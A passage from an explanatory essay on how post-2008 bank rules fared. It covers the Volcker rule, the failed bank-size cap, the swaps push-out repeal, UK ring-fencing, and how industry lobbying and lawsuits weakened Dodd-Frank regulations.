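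Public anger did little to protect the rules later. In 2023 voters still disliked Wall Street, but no popular movement supported the regulators who wanted banks to hold more capital. The banks advertised on national television, presenting the issue as a question about the price of mortgages, although Culpepper's theory would lead one to expect them to keep it quiet. Swiss business associations had similarly presented an inheritance tax as a question about small firms.

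## Did it change the size and structure of the banks?

Public anger did not break up any of the largest American banks. The six biggest hold about three-quarters more assets than they did in 2007, partly because the government helped them take over failing competitors. Limits on banks' activities had more success. The American ban on proprietary trading and the British rule separating retail from investment banking both changed what banks do and are still in force, although governments have since loosened them.

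### The demand to bring back Glass-Steagall

Many critics wanted governments to make the largest banks small enough to fail safely and to stop banks from trading with government-insured deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to check what their bank does with their money, so the bank can borrow from them cheaply and gamble.

The United States had separated deposits from trading once before. In 1933, after thousands of banks failed and Senate hearings exposed how National City Bank sold bad securities to its own customers, Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act. Banks that took deposits could no longer underwrite corporate securities (sell new issues for companies) or deal in them, and securities firms could no longer take deposits. A bank also could not belong to the same group as a firm that mainly dealt in securities. Firms had a year to choose between the two businesses. J.P.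 Morgan & Co. kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley.

Glass-Steagall passes all four tests. It took effect quickly, covered the most resented banks, forced them to give up profitable businesses and lasted for more than sixty years, though it weakened toward the end. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks own securities firms that earned up to 5% of their revenue from the forbidden business, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25%. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned a large securities firm, before the law clearly allowed such a combination to last. Congress repealed the ban on these combinations in 1999.

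After 2008, restoring the Glass-Steagall Act became the standard demand of people who thought Dodd-Frank was too weak. Occupy Wall Street, the movement that camped near the New York Stock Exchange in 2011, praised the act, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a modern version, as Langford describes. Sanford Weill, who had built Citigroup through the 1998 merger, called in 2012 for banks to be split up. The Republican and Democratic platforms both called for some form of Glass-Steagall in 2016, but Congress never came close to passing one.

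### The vote to cap bank size

Senators Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware proposed a direct limit on bank size. According to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, their amendment to the Dodd-Frank bill would have stopped any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. It would also have capped a bank's liabilities other than deposits at 2% of gross domestic product (GDP), then about $290 billion, with a 3% cap for financial firms that did not own a bank. JPMorgan Chase had roughly $930 billion of such liabilities, so it would have had to shed about two-thirds of them.

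A 1994 law already stopped a bank from buying another if the purchase would take it above 10% of national deposits, but the bank could still pass 10% by attracting customers. Brown and Kaufman wanted the 10% cap to apply however a bank had grown.

The Senate rejected the amendment 61 to 33 on May 6, 2010, nine days after the Goldman Sachs hearing. HuffPost (2010) reported that three Republicans voted for it, including Tom Coburn and Richard Shelby, who had negotiated for his party. Christopher Dodd, the Democrat in charge of the reform bill, voted against it, and the Obama administration opposed it.

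This result fits Culpepper's theory poorly, because the public was paying about as much attention to banks as it ever would and the banks still won. The pattern of votes fits the theory better. The American Prospect noted that nine of the thirteen Democratic incumbents facing re-election voted for the cap. Fewer than half of the other senators in the Democratic caucus did. Two of the four incumbents who did not support it represented New York, home of several of the banks. Senators facing re-election seem to have been more willing to vote against the banks, but only about a third of the Senate is up for election at a time.

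Congress adopted milder limits instead. A financial firm may not make an acquisition that would give it more than 10% of the liabilities of all American financial firms, though regulators can make an exception for a failing bank. A bank can still grow past the limit without acquisitions. Regulators can also order a firm that poses a grave threat to financial stability to sell parts of itself, but they have never used this power.

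### What the Volcker rule bans

The ban on proprietary trading is named after Paul Volcker, a former Fed chair who had urged the Obama administration to adopt it. The Senate bill at first contained only a weak version, which Common Dreams (2010) summed up as "do a study and think about implementing". Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin wrote a stronger version and attached it to another senator's amendment, but it died when that senator withdrew his amendment. Common Dreams argued that the banks must have feared losing, since otherwise they would have welcomed a vote. That is a reasonable guess, but there was no vote to confirm it.

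The stronger version then largely won in the negotiations between the House and the Senate, helped by the anger that Levin's hearing had revived. Scott Brown, one of the Republicans whose votes the Democrats needed, obtained a concession that lets banks invest up to 3% of their capital in hedge funds and private equity funds.

The final law bans banks from proprietary trading and from owning such funds, with exceptions, as WilmerHale's *Financial Regulators Issue Proposed Rulemaking Revising Volcker Rule Restrictions and Compliance Requirements* (2018) explains. The ban covers any company that owns an insured bank and the rest of its group, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had put themselves under the Fed's supervision in September 2008 to get safer access to emergency loans. Banks also may not rescue funds they sponsor, according to PolicyRisk, a website on regulation. Bear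 Stearns did this in 2007, when it lent $1.6 billion to one of its failing hedge funds.

The ban on proprietary trading is hard to apply because of its exceptions. Banks may still trade government bonds, underwrite new securities, hedge their own risks and make markets, which means buying securities from clients who want to sell and holding them until other clients want to buy. Suppose a trader buys $50 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund on Monday and sells them three weeks later for $51 million. This is market-making if the trader expected clients to want the bonds, but proprietary trading if the trader was betting that the price would rise. The transactions are identical in both cases, so an examiner has to judge the purpose from the trader's records and usual behaviour.

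Five agencies approved the final text on December 10, 2013, and most of it applied from July 2015. It allowed a market-maker to hold only as much as clients could reasonably be expected to want in the near term. Regulators presumed that any position held for less than 60 days was proprietary unless the bank could show otherwise. A hedge had to reduce a specific, identifiable risk. The agencies had tightened this requirement after JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on London trades that it had described as hedging. Each large bank's chief executive also had to attest every year that the bank had a compliance programme. Macartney and colleagues count the rule as a real defeat for the banks, partly because it made them justify trading they did for customers.

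### How regulators loosened it

Regulators began changing the Volcker Rule within weeks. In January 2014 they relaxed it for some collateralized debt obligations, securities backed by pools of debt, which many small banks owned. By the next day, according to GlobalCapital's *Now, Push To Ease Volcker Rule On CLOs*, lawmakers and the industry were preparing to ask for similar treatment of collateralized loan obligations, which are backed by loans to companies.

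The 2018 law that relaxed Dodd-Frank exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets and little trading from the Volcker rule, and regulators were also rewriting the rule for other banks. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Proposes Overhaul of Volcker Rule to Tailor Compliance Burdens* (2018) described a plan to sort banks by how much they traded and apply the strictest procedures to the most active. The plan also proposed a new test for proprietary trading, based on how a bank recorded a position in its accounts. Banks said this test would cover more trades than the old rule did. Their complaints led regulators to consider starting again, according to American Banker's *Volcker 2.0 is said to face do-over after Wall Street complaints*.

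The agencies dropped the new test and finished the revision in 2019. GlobalCapital's *Volcker rule undergoes slimming regime* called the result "simplified and watered down" and noted that the threshold for the strictest treatment was $20 billion in trading assets. The biggest trading banks remained above that threshold, but two other changes helped them. If a bank held a position for 60 days or more, regulators would now presume it was not proprietary, and they stopped presuming that shorter positions were. They would also presume that a market-maker was complying if it stayed within risk limits that the bank itself had set, although examiners could challenge those limits.

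In 2020 the agencies relaxed the restrictions on funds. Banks could invest in venture capital funds and in funds that mainly make loans, and the owners of collateralized loan obligations got part of what they had asked for in 2014. Regulators were still adjusting this area in December 2026. Newsroom America reported that month that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had set out conditions for banks to invest in venture capital funds they don't control. The ban on proprietary trading remains in force.

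### What the ban did to trading

The largest banks gave up their most obvious proprietary trading before the rule was final. Between 2010 and 2012, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and others closed the desks that did only this kind of trading, and Morgan Stanley agreed to let its best-known such desk become an independent firm. These changes are good evidence that the law affected the banks' behaviour.

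Those desks were only a small part of the banks, however. Congress's audit office found in 2011 that the desks at the six largest firms had usually produced a few percent or less of total revenue since 2006. Their gains and losses over four and a half years nearly cancelled out, for a combined loss of about $221 million. The mortgage securities that did the most damage in 2008 were mostly held elsewhere in the banks. But the office could count only the desks that traded solely for the bank, not bets by market-makers, which are much harder to measure.

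In 2019, Fed economists Antonio Falato, Diana Iercosan and Filip Zikes measured those hidden bets more directly, using confidential weekly data on banks' trading profits. If traders are mainly serving customers, their profits should not depend much on whether the stock market goes up. Before the rule they did depend on it, and banks reduced this exposure substantially afterwards. Jussi Keppo and Josef Korte found that after the law was announced, banks with large trading businesses shrank them relative to other banks, but their overall risk did not fall. They seem to have taken more risk elsewhere to make up for it.

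The Volcker rule also made some corporate bonds harder to sell just when their owners most needed buyers. Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou studied corporate bonds that lost their investment-grade rating, which forces some insurers and funds to sell. Dealers belonging to banks under the rule became less willing to buy these bonds and hold them. Other dealers stepped in but did not fully replace them. This was predictable, because the rule made it risky for a bank to hold a large inventory.

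The Volcker rule therefore passes all four tests, though it is weaker now than it was in 2013. Whether it made the banks safer is much less certain. The trading risk that banks gave up may have moved to hedge funds, some of which borrow from the same banks.

### The derivatives rule that never took full effect

Dodd-Frank also contained a rule about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a commodity or a company's debt. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas wanted banks with insured deposits to stop dealing in a large class of derivatives called swaps. The banks could have moved the business to a separate company in the same group, with its own capital. That company would have paid more to borrow than the insured bank, so the banks had a strong reason to object.

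Congress narrowed the provision before passing it. Insured banks could keep swaps on interest rates and currencies, which made up most of the market, but had to move out most swaps on commodities and shares, along with the riskier contracts on companies' debt. Regulators gave large banks until July 2015 to comply, but in December 2014 Congress repealed most of the requirement in a $1.1 trillion spending bill needed to keep the government open. Only certain swaps based on asset-backed securities still had to move. Many Democrats objected to the repeal, but the House passed the bill 219 to 206.

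The repeal in the 2014 spending bill used nearly the same language as an earlier House bill with the same purpose. In May 2013 The New York Times reported, from emails it had seen, that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the House bill's 85 lines, and that lawmakers had copied two important paragraphs almost word for word. The reporting supports the claim that Citigroup largely drafted the text, but it does not show that Citigroup alone got it into the spending bill. Other large banks also lobbied for it, and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan reportedly telephoned lawmakers before the vote.

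The provision also had critics who did not work for banks. In 2010 Volcker himself thought it went further than necessary, and Sheila Bair, then head of the agency that insures deposits, warned that it could push derivatives to companies with less capital and weaker supervision. Their objections make the repeal easier to defend on its merits. Still, the provision fails the first test, since most of it was repealed before any large bank had to obey it.

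### Britain's ring-fence and Europe's abandoned plan

Britain came closer to Glass-Steagall than the United States did. In 2011 the Independent Commission on Banking, which the government had set up after the crisis, recommended that large banks put their retail business into a separate company. Parliament made this law in 2013, and it took full effect in January 2019. The separate company, known as the ring-fenced bank, holds the deposits of households and small firms. It has its own board and capital and may not do most investment banking or lend freely to other financial firms. Unlike Glass-Steagall, the law lets one parent company own both a ring-fenced bank and an investment bank. It aims to let retail customers keep using their accounts if the investment bank fails.

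Ring-fencing originally applied to banking groups with more than £25 billion in retail deposits. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK now have ring-fenced banks. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) cites research by Bank of England economists Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott, which found that retail deposits were about 0.7 percentage points cheaper than borrowing from markets between 2010 and 2019. Ring-fencing stops an investment bank from using these deposits. Chavaz and Elliott also found that the affected groups used more of their deposits for mortgages and cut back on credit lines and underwriting for large companies. Goldman Sachs, not yet covered, stopped accepting new customers at its British savings bank in 2020 as deposits approached the threshold.

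These responses show that the ring-fence constrains the banks, but some of its specific rules may not. In 2025 the government let ring-fenced banks invest modest amounts in small companies' shares. HM Treasury's July 2026 consultation paper reports that the banks have made little use of this, so the old ban probably constrained them little.

The government has been loosening the regime in stages. In February 2025 it raised the threshold to £35 billion and exempted some banks that do little trading. In May 2026 it proposed a "New Growth Allowance" that would let each ring-fenced bank do some otherwise forbidden business, up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk. A bank with £150 billion of these would have an allowance of £15 billion, which would cover £30 billion of loans with a risk weight of 50%. The Treasury estimates that the allowance could support up to £80 billion of financing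 across the industry.

The government refused to let groups share financial resources across the ring-fence because this could undermine the regime, according to the law firm Freshfields. Some banks had wanted much more. Reuters' *Britain eases banks' ring-fencing rules* (2026) reported that Barclays was the only ring-fenced bank to oppose significant reform, and quoted an analyst who accused the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, of timidity for not abolishing the rules. A bill that would give regulators more freedom to change the rules was still in the House of Commons on November 27, 2026, according to the UK Parliament website. The Treasury does not expect to complete the allowance until 2027. The ring-fence outlasted the change of government in 2024, and for now it passes all four tests.

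The European Union attempted a similar reform and abandoned it. In 2012 an expert group under Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank, recommended that large banks move their trading into separate companies. The European Commission proposed a law in 2014 that would have banned proprietary trading at the largest banks and let supervisors order them to separate other trading. Member governments agreed on a softer version, but the European Parliament could not agree on a position, and the Commission announced in 2017 that it would withdraw the proposal. Macartney and colleagues write that the largest banks and national authorities "effectively vetoed" the separation plan. France and Germany had already passed national laws that left their universal banks, which combine deposits with investment banking, largely intact. Both governments saw these banks as important lenders to domestic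 companies and had little reason to accept a stricter European law.

### Why the largest banks grew

The crisis made several American banks larger. In 2008 JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns with the Fed's help and took over the banking business of Washington Mutual, which regulators had seized. Bank of America bought Countrywide, a mortgage lender, and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch the weekend Lehman failed. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, a larger bank. A government trying to avoid another sudden failure wants a buyer with plenty of money and customers' confidence, and in a panic often only the largest banks have both.

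The companies' annual reports show the result:

| Assets, in trillions of dollars | End of 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.56 | 4.00 |
| Bank of America | 1.72 | 3.26 |
| Citigroup | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| Wells Fargo | 0.58 | 1.93 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.12 | 1.68 |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Total | 8.2 | 14.4 |

The economy roughly doubled in money terms over the same years, so these six banks' assets fell from about 57% of GDP to about 49%. Sherrod Brown had put them at more than 63% in the 2010 debate, according to MapLight's *Wall Street Reform* (2010). The fall is larger if one includes the five firms that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo took over. Those firms had another $2.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2007, which brought the total for all eleven to about three-quarters of GDP. The remaining banks as a group have therefore not outgrown the economy,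 but JPMorgan has. Its share of American deposits also rose, from about 7% in 2007 to more than 11% in 2024, and the share held by the four largest deposit-takers rose from about a quarter to about a third.

Two rules have nevertheless limited bank size. One is the capital surcharge on the biggest banks, which discourages them from growing. In 2015, JPMorgan turned away about $200 billion of large corporate and financial deposits, partly to reduce its surcharge. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Fed will vote on December 10, 2026 on final capital and surcharge rules for banks with more than $20 trillion in combined assets. The proposed version would lower the cost of being large.

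The stricter limit applied only to Wells Fargo. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, because its staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Wells Fargo had to turn business away while its competitors grew, and the Fed lifted the cap only in June 2025, after the bank had repaired its controls. The cap shows that regulators can stop a giant bank from growing, but they used it to punish one bank's misconduct.

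### Would breaking up the banks have prevented the crisis?

Many of the firms that failed in 2008 would have been legal under Glass-Steagall. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG had no large deposit businesses, and Washington Mutual was a savings bank. In Britain, Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied too heavily on borrowing from markets. Even Common Dreams' *How Wall Street Killed Financial Reform*, a fierce 2012 attack on the banks, says that speculation had moved into newer markets outside the system that Congress built in the 1930s. A strict separation might also have prevented Bank of America from buying Merrill Lynch and left the government with another investment bank to rescue.

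Citigroup is the best case on the other side. The repeal of Glass-Steagall had made groups like it possible, and it needed one of the largest rescues. But its most damaging losses came from mortgage securities and related funds. Separating commercial from investment banking would have prevented those losses only if it had also stopped the deposit-taking bank from holding or financing such assets. Canada's large universal banks, which combine both businesses, needed no government capital in 2008.

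A cap on size addresses a different problem, which is that governments dare not let a giant bank fail. The cap would help if smaller banks failed one at a time, but in the early 1930s thousands of small American banks failed within a few years, because a bank that lends in one area loses money whenever that area's economy does badly. Supporters of a cap can reply that smaller banks would also have less political power, which would be a benefit even if the cap did not prevent a particular crisis.

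Both sides could find some evidence in the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was small enough to comply with Brown and Kaufman's proposed limits, yet the government protected all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks. Seven weeks later regulators seized First Republic, a bank of similar size, and sold most of it to JPMorgan. JPMorgan already had more than 10% of national deposits, so the 1994 law would normally have forbidden the purchase, but the law makes an exception for failing banks.

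## How did the industry weaken the rules after the law had passed?

Banks and their trade associations won many changes to the Dodd-Frank rules while agencies were still writing them, and business groups persuaded courts to strike down a few of the final rules. Studies of share prices suggest that lobbying was worth billions of dollars to the firms that did it, though the studies don't establish that lobbying caused the gains. The banks also lost some of these disputes, partly because a few small expert groups argued for strict rules. Some of the changes the industry won corrected mistakes in the drafts.

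### Why the contest moved to the agencies

Dodd-Frank left most of the hard decisions to regulators. Krawiec reports in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* that 148 of the law's provisions required agencies to write rules and another 182 allowed them to. For example, five agencies had to work out where proprietary trading ended and market-making began.

Few voters followed this work. In November 2010 the Republicans, nearly all of whom had voted against the act, won control of the House. The day after the election, Spencer Bachus, the senior Republican on the House committee that oversees finance, urged regulators to minimise the Volcker rule's "very real costs".

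The procedure also favours firms that can pay for expertise. An agency may have to defend its rule in court, so it gives more attention to a detailed legal or economic argument than to an angry letter. *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) quotes a newspaper report that one law firm charged about $100,000 for a 17-page letter on how to define a bank-owned hedge fund. It also cites research by Hye Young You, which found that firms and trade associations across all industries spent about 41% of their lobbying money between 1998 and 2012 on bills that Congress had already passed.

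Official lobbying figures miss much of this activity because people who represent clients before an agency often do not have to register as lobbyists. Of the 6,155 people who met the Federal Reserve about Dodd-Frank between 2010 and 2018, only 953 had registered (Harvard Gazette, 2024). *Banks' Lobbying Determinants* (Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu, 2021) reports that financial firms spent more than $9 billion on lobbying between 1998 and 2020, with insurers spending the most. It also finds that banks with more revenue from trading and securitization increased their lobbying after the bill appeared. This shows which banks thought they had the most to lose, but not what their lobbying achieved.

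### Letters and meetings about the Volcker rule

In autumn 2010, a year before a draft regulation existed, a council of regulators asked the public how to apply the Volcker rule. Krawiec analysed the roughly 8,000 replies and found that 7,316 (91%) were copies or near-copies of a form letter that three campaign groups had given their supporters. One person accused the banks of trying to cheat ordinary workers again, and another wrote only "regulate". People who wrote their own letters used 86 words on average, while the main securities trade association sent 19,500.

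The citizens' letters showed regulators that people were angry, but hardly any suggested how to tell market-making from proprietary trading, which was what the regulators needed to know.

The financial industry also dominated private meetings with the agencies writing the Volcker Rule. Krawiec counted 449 contacts in the records of five agencies between July 2010 and October 2011, when most of the agencies published their draft. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for 93.1% of them. Reform groups, unions, researchers, Paul Volcker and the rule's Senate sponsors together had 31 contacts, while JPMorgan Chase alone had 27. When a bank brought its law firm to a meeting, the count seems to include both, but leaving out the law firms lowers the industry's share only to 92.5%.

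Regulators heard little disagreement from within the financial industry because hedge funds mostly asked them to let banks keep investing in the funds, and large investors hardly took part. Both groups might have supported a strict rule, since hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and large investors are the clients whom Senators Merkley and Levin said they wanted to protect from conflicts of interest.

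These counts measure how much effort each side made, not whether it succeeded. The banks held nearly all the early meetings but still lost on some points, such as the final rule's stricter requirement for hedging.

### What lobbying was worth to the firms

Share prices give some evidence that banks' comments weakened the rules. If a new rule is more lenient than traders expected, shares in the affected banks should rise within minutes of the announcement. Libgober and Carpenter found that after the Fed announced its Dodd-Frank rules, shares in banks that had commented on them did better than shares in banks that had not, by a combined $3.2 billion to $7 billion. But banks are most likely to comment on the rules that affect them most, and a lenient rule would help those banks more even if the Fed had ignored their comments.

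Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, reduced this problem by comparing each firm with its most similar competitor, matched on size, political spending and the number of lawyers in senior positions, among other things. Firms that had met the Fed before it proposed a rule gained a total of $1.5 billion to $5 billion more from the proposal than these competitors did. Firms that had commented gained no more from the final rule than similar firms that had not, which casts some doubt on the earlier estimate for comments.

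Libgober thinks meetings work better because they reach the staff in charge of a rule while they still have choices to make. He is cautious about claiming causation, since firms may ask for meetings when they expect to gain the most. Changes in share prices also don't capture concessions that traders had already expected.

Timing helped the Fed's cap on debit card fees survive, though at a higher level than first proposed. Dodd-Frank required the Fed to ensure that the fees banks earn on debit card payments were reasonable. Staff surveyed 131 banks and proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost. Several members of the Fed's Board doubted that it should set prices at all, the proposal drew 11,000 comments, and a bill to undo the policy nearly passed the Senate. Staff had already built the rule around a cap, and the cap survived, but the Fed raised it to about 21 cents, the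 cost at the 80th percentile. At 12 cents, about half the surveyed banks could not have covered their costs, compared with about a fifth at 21 cents.

Small banks had less success. The act exempted them, but they feared the cap would lower their fees too, and their trade association asked for a separate fee scale. The Fed did not adopt one, according to *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024). Fed officials had met individually with several large banks while developing the rule, but with no small ones.

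Other research compares firms' requests with the final rules. Libgober read 215 letters from listed companies and recorded the first three requests in each. The Fed granted at least part of a request to about 75% of the companies, but only 5% got all three in full. Companies that got something also had better share returns in the hour after the announcement than those that got nothing. The Fed might have made some of these changes anyway, or made them because many others had asked.

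Carpenter and colleagues used software to search all 264,709 comments on Dodd-Frank rules at seven agencies for ten-word phrases that also appeared in the final rule but not in the draft. Richer companies had more of their wording repeated. The best explanation was that their letters contained more technical language and legal citations. Each additional citation was associated with about 14 more repeated words. Donations to politicians explained little of the difference.

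This method may be better at showing which comments an agency considered than which it accepted. The final documents include long preambles in which agencies describe and answer comments, so an agency can repeat a company's words while rejecting its request. In one earlier study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the commission was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying, but in another, richer commenters were no more likely to win changes. The evidence that money gets companies a more careful hearing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gets them the rules they want.

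### Winning in court

In August 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule allowing shareholders who had owned at least 3% of a company for three years to put their own board candidates on the company's ballot papers. Dodd-Frank had explicitly authorised such a rule. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, and the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and the commission suspended the rule during the case.

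A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2011, making it the first Dodd-Frank regulation to be overturned in court. By law the commission must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and investment. Justia's case summary, *Business Roundtable, et al. v. SEC* (2011), says the court found, among other faults, that the commission had presented costs and benefits inconsistently and had not put figures on some costs or explained why it couldn't. The court called one part of the commission's reasoning "unutterably mindless", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*.

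Guynn (2013) writes in *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable* that the court's review appeared to go well beyond the usual standard and gave the agency little or no deference. Forecasting how often shareholders will use a new right, and how that will affect companies, is partly guesswork. If judges demand precise figures, a well-funded opponent can nearly always find a weakness in the agency's estimates.

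The board election rule never took effect, so it fails the first test for a binding constraint. It was not specifically a limit on banks, and shareholders later won similar rights at most of the largest companies by campaigning company by company. But the ruling gave every financial agency a reason to spend longer on economic analysis. In 2012, after two financial trade associations sued, another federal court struck down limits on the size of traders' bets on commodities such as oil and wheat. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission did not finish a replacement until 2020.

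The industry also used the courts to challenge supervision. In December 2014 the council of regulators that had put AIG under the Fed's supervision did the same to MetLife, another giant insurer. Dodd-Frank allowed this if a company's failure could endanger the financial system. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision. She found that the council had ignored its own guidelines and not considered what the decision would cost the company, according to Courthouse News' *MetLife Escapes 'Too Big to Fail' Designation*. The government appealed, but the next administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

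MetLife's argument had some merit, because expensive requirements can themselves weaken a company. But Congress had created the power to prevent another near-collapse like AIG's, and the council had designated only four companies. It released GE Capital in 2016, after that company had sold most of its lending businesses. Those sales are good evidence that designation could change a firm's behaviour. The council then released AIG and Prudential, and by October 2018 no company was under this supervision, although the law was still in place.

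Eugene Scalia argued all three cases for the industry. Few campaign groups could afford a specialist like him for that long. Once firms had shown they could win, the threat of a lawsuit was sometimes enough to gain concessions, as when the Fed agreed to make its stress test more transparent.

### Delay, exemptions and budgets

Dodd-Frank gave regulators six months to study the Volcker rule and another nine to adopt it, so the rule was due in October 2011. Regulators had only a draft by then, and they adopted the final rule more than two years late.

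Firms often asked for delays. Libgober explains that a delay lets a bank keep earning money from a practice until the ban starts, that a friendlier Congress or administration may arrive in the meantime, and that "rules delayed may become rules never made". Agencies have yet to make the joint rule on bankers' pay, for example. But they would have missed many of the deadlines even without lobbying, because Congress had ordered hundreds of rules at once and several required five or six agencies to agree.

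Exemptions can narrow a rule without attracting much notice. In a February 2012 letter, Goldman Sachs asked regulators to exclude credit funds, which mainly make loans, from the Volcker rule. Regulators excluded them in 2020. Many others had also asked for changes to the restrictions on funds, so Goldman's letter may have made little difference, but the case shows that an industry can win an exemption years after requesting it, once regulators are willing to grant it.

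A bigger exemption concerned derivatives. *The Second Half* (Pagliari 2018) describes how Dodd-Frank brought most privately traded derivatives under federal oversight, reversing a decision Congress had made a decade earlier. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission first proposed that any firm dealing in more than $100 million of swaps a year should register as a dealer and follow strict rules. In 2012 it set the threshold at $8 billion, eighty times as high. The threshold was due to fall to $3 billion, but in 2018 the commission made the $8 billion figure permanent. It argued that the dealers already registered took part in nearly all swaps, so a lower threshold would have added many small firms but little of the market. The biggest banks had to register under either figure.

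Opponents could also limit an agency's funding. The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation fund themselves, but Congress sets the budgets of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Both needed more staff to carry out Dodd-Frank. Krawiec notes that critics used the budget debates to complain that these agencies paid too little attention to the economic effects of their rules. For 2012 the CFTC asked for $308 million, and Congress gave it about $205 million. Congress denied the agencies much of the money they needed to produce the additional economic analysis that courts required.

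### People who move between banks and agencies

In 2014 a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then working at Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential documents about a bank from a former colleague still at the Fed. Goldman fired him and paid $50 million to New York State's regulator, and the Fed later fined it another $36.3 million. Cases like this lead people to suspect that officials go easy on banks that might employ them.

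Libgober and Carpenter wrote in 2018 that every study they knew of on the "revolving door" between agencies and industry had failed to find an effect. They did not rule out that officials take an argument more seriously when it comes from a past or future employer. This would be hard to measure, because the officials might sincerely believe the argument.

The evidence is stronger for Congress. *Three's Company* (Igan and Mishra, 2011) examined financial bills between 1999 and 2006 to find legislators who changed position when a similar bill came back. Legislators were more likely to switch towards deregulation when financial firms spent more on lobbying, and the link was twice as strong when the firms used a lobbyist who had once worked for that legislator. Firms may have hired these lobbyists to approach legislators who were already wavering, so this does not prove that the connection changed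 votes.

Lobbying may also affect how strictly regulators enforce existing rules. Gibson Brandon and Odabasioglu cite a 2018 study by Thomas Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied. The profitability of those banks later fell by almost half compared with other banks, which makes it less convincing that they faced fewer actions because they were better run.

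### The reform groups

Some groups that wanted strict rules did more than send form letters. Kelleher, the president of Better Markets, a small non-profit that works on financial regulation, told Congress in *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Customers, Credit, and Job Creators* (2012) that it had filed almost 100 comment letters and met regulators dozens of times by July 2012. Occupy the SEC, a group from the Occupy Wall Street movement, sent more than 300 pages of comments on the draft Volcker rule. Its members included former finance professionals, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*, so they could point to particular loopholes.

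The same draft also drew a record number of public comments. Claypool and Naylor put the total at more than 17,000 (*In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule*), with over 15,700 coming through a campaign by Public Citizen, the consumer group they worked for. Most of these repeated a letter the group had supplied. The comments made it harder for regulators to say nobody cared, while Occupy the SEC's letter gave regulators arguments they could use.

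Ziegler and Woolley (2016), in *After Dodd-Frank*, conclude that small advocacy groups were much more successful against the financial industry than existing theories predict. They studied the rules on derivatives trading and on risks to the financial system as a whole. In their account, the groups kept attention on the goals of the reform, supplied expertise, and joined with others in what they call a "stability alliance". This kept the industry from dominating the process as much as it had in earlier reforms.

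This is compatible with Krawiec's counts, because a regulator who already wants a strict rule may need only one good argument for it. But such case studies can't show what the rules would have been without the groups. If James is right that strictness depends largely on regulators' own ideas and concern for their reputations, the groups may have succeeded mainly where regulators already agreed with them.

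The finding suggests amending Culpepper's theory of quiet politics to allow that a few experts can remove some of business's advantage without drawing public attention to the issue.

Macartney and colleagues also found that banks' influence varied by issue and country. The EU's MiFID II law threatened profitable business by changing how banks charged for research and moving some trading to more transparent markets. Britain licensed many new banks and online lenders to compete with the established ones, while some other European governments protected their largest banks. American and British authorities imposed heavy fines for misconduct, though some researchers think banks negotiated terms that made the fines less severe than they looked. Macartney and colleagues warn against treating every outcome that suits banks as proof that banks controlled the decision.

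### The industry's case for the changes

Banks and their lawyers had a good case against parts of the Volcker rule. Congress had defined hedge funds and private equity funds by two legal exemptions that many other organisations use. As Krawiec explains, a strict reading could have covered employees' pension funds and a parent company's ordinary investments in its subsidiary, which Congress does not seem to have intended. It would also have missed some commodity funds that carried similar risks. Many of the banks' customers joined them in warning that a strict ban on trading would make securities harder to buy and sell, and later research on downgraded corporate bonds partly supported that warning.

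A chapter published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, makes a similar complaint about the rules for trading swaps. It supports reform but argues that these rules split the market into artificial segments, which made swaps harder to trade and increased the danger that the law was supposed to reduce. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano traces the high cost of carrying out the act to its political origins, which fits her broader argument that Congress legislates too quickly after a crisis. If she is right, some of the changes that look like weakening were part of the slower work of making a hurried law usable.

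One way to tell a correction from a concession is to ask whether the changed rule still does what Congress wanted. A ban on owning hedge funds still does so if it leaves out pension funds. The 2019 change on market-making is harder to defend, because it relies on risk limits set by the firms Congress wanted to restrain. The debit card cap is less clear. Congress asked for reasonable fees and banks' costs differed widely, so a fair-minded regulator could have chosen either 12 cents or 21.

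## Why did some limits last while others were repealed?

Limits lasted best when regulators had finished the detailed rules, when governments had agreed on them internationally, or when an organised group gained from keeping them. Public concern made less difference. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks the other limits were loosened because organised interests wear down useful rules once voters stop paying attention. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks they were loosened because Congress writes poor rules in a panic, many of which need correcting.

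### Decay or correction?

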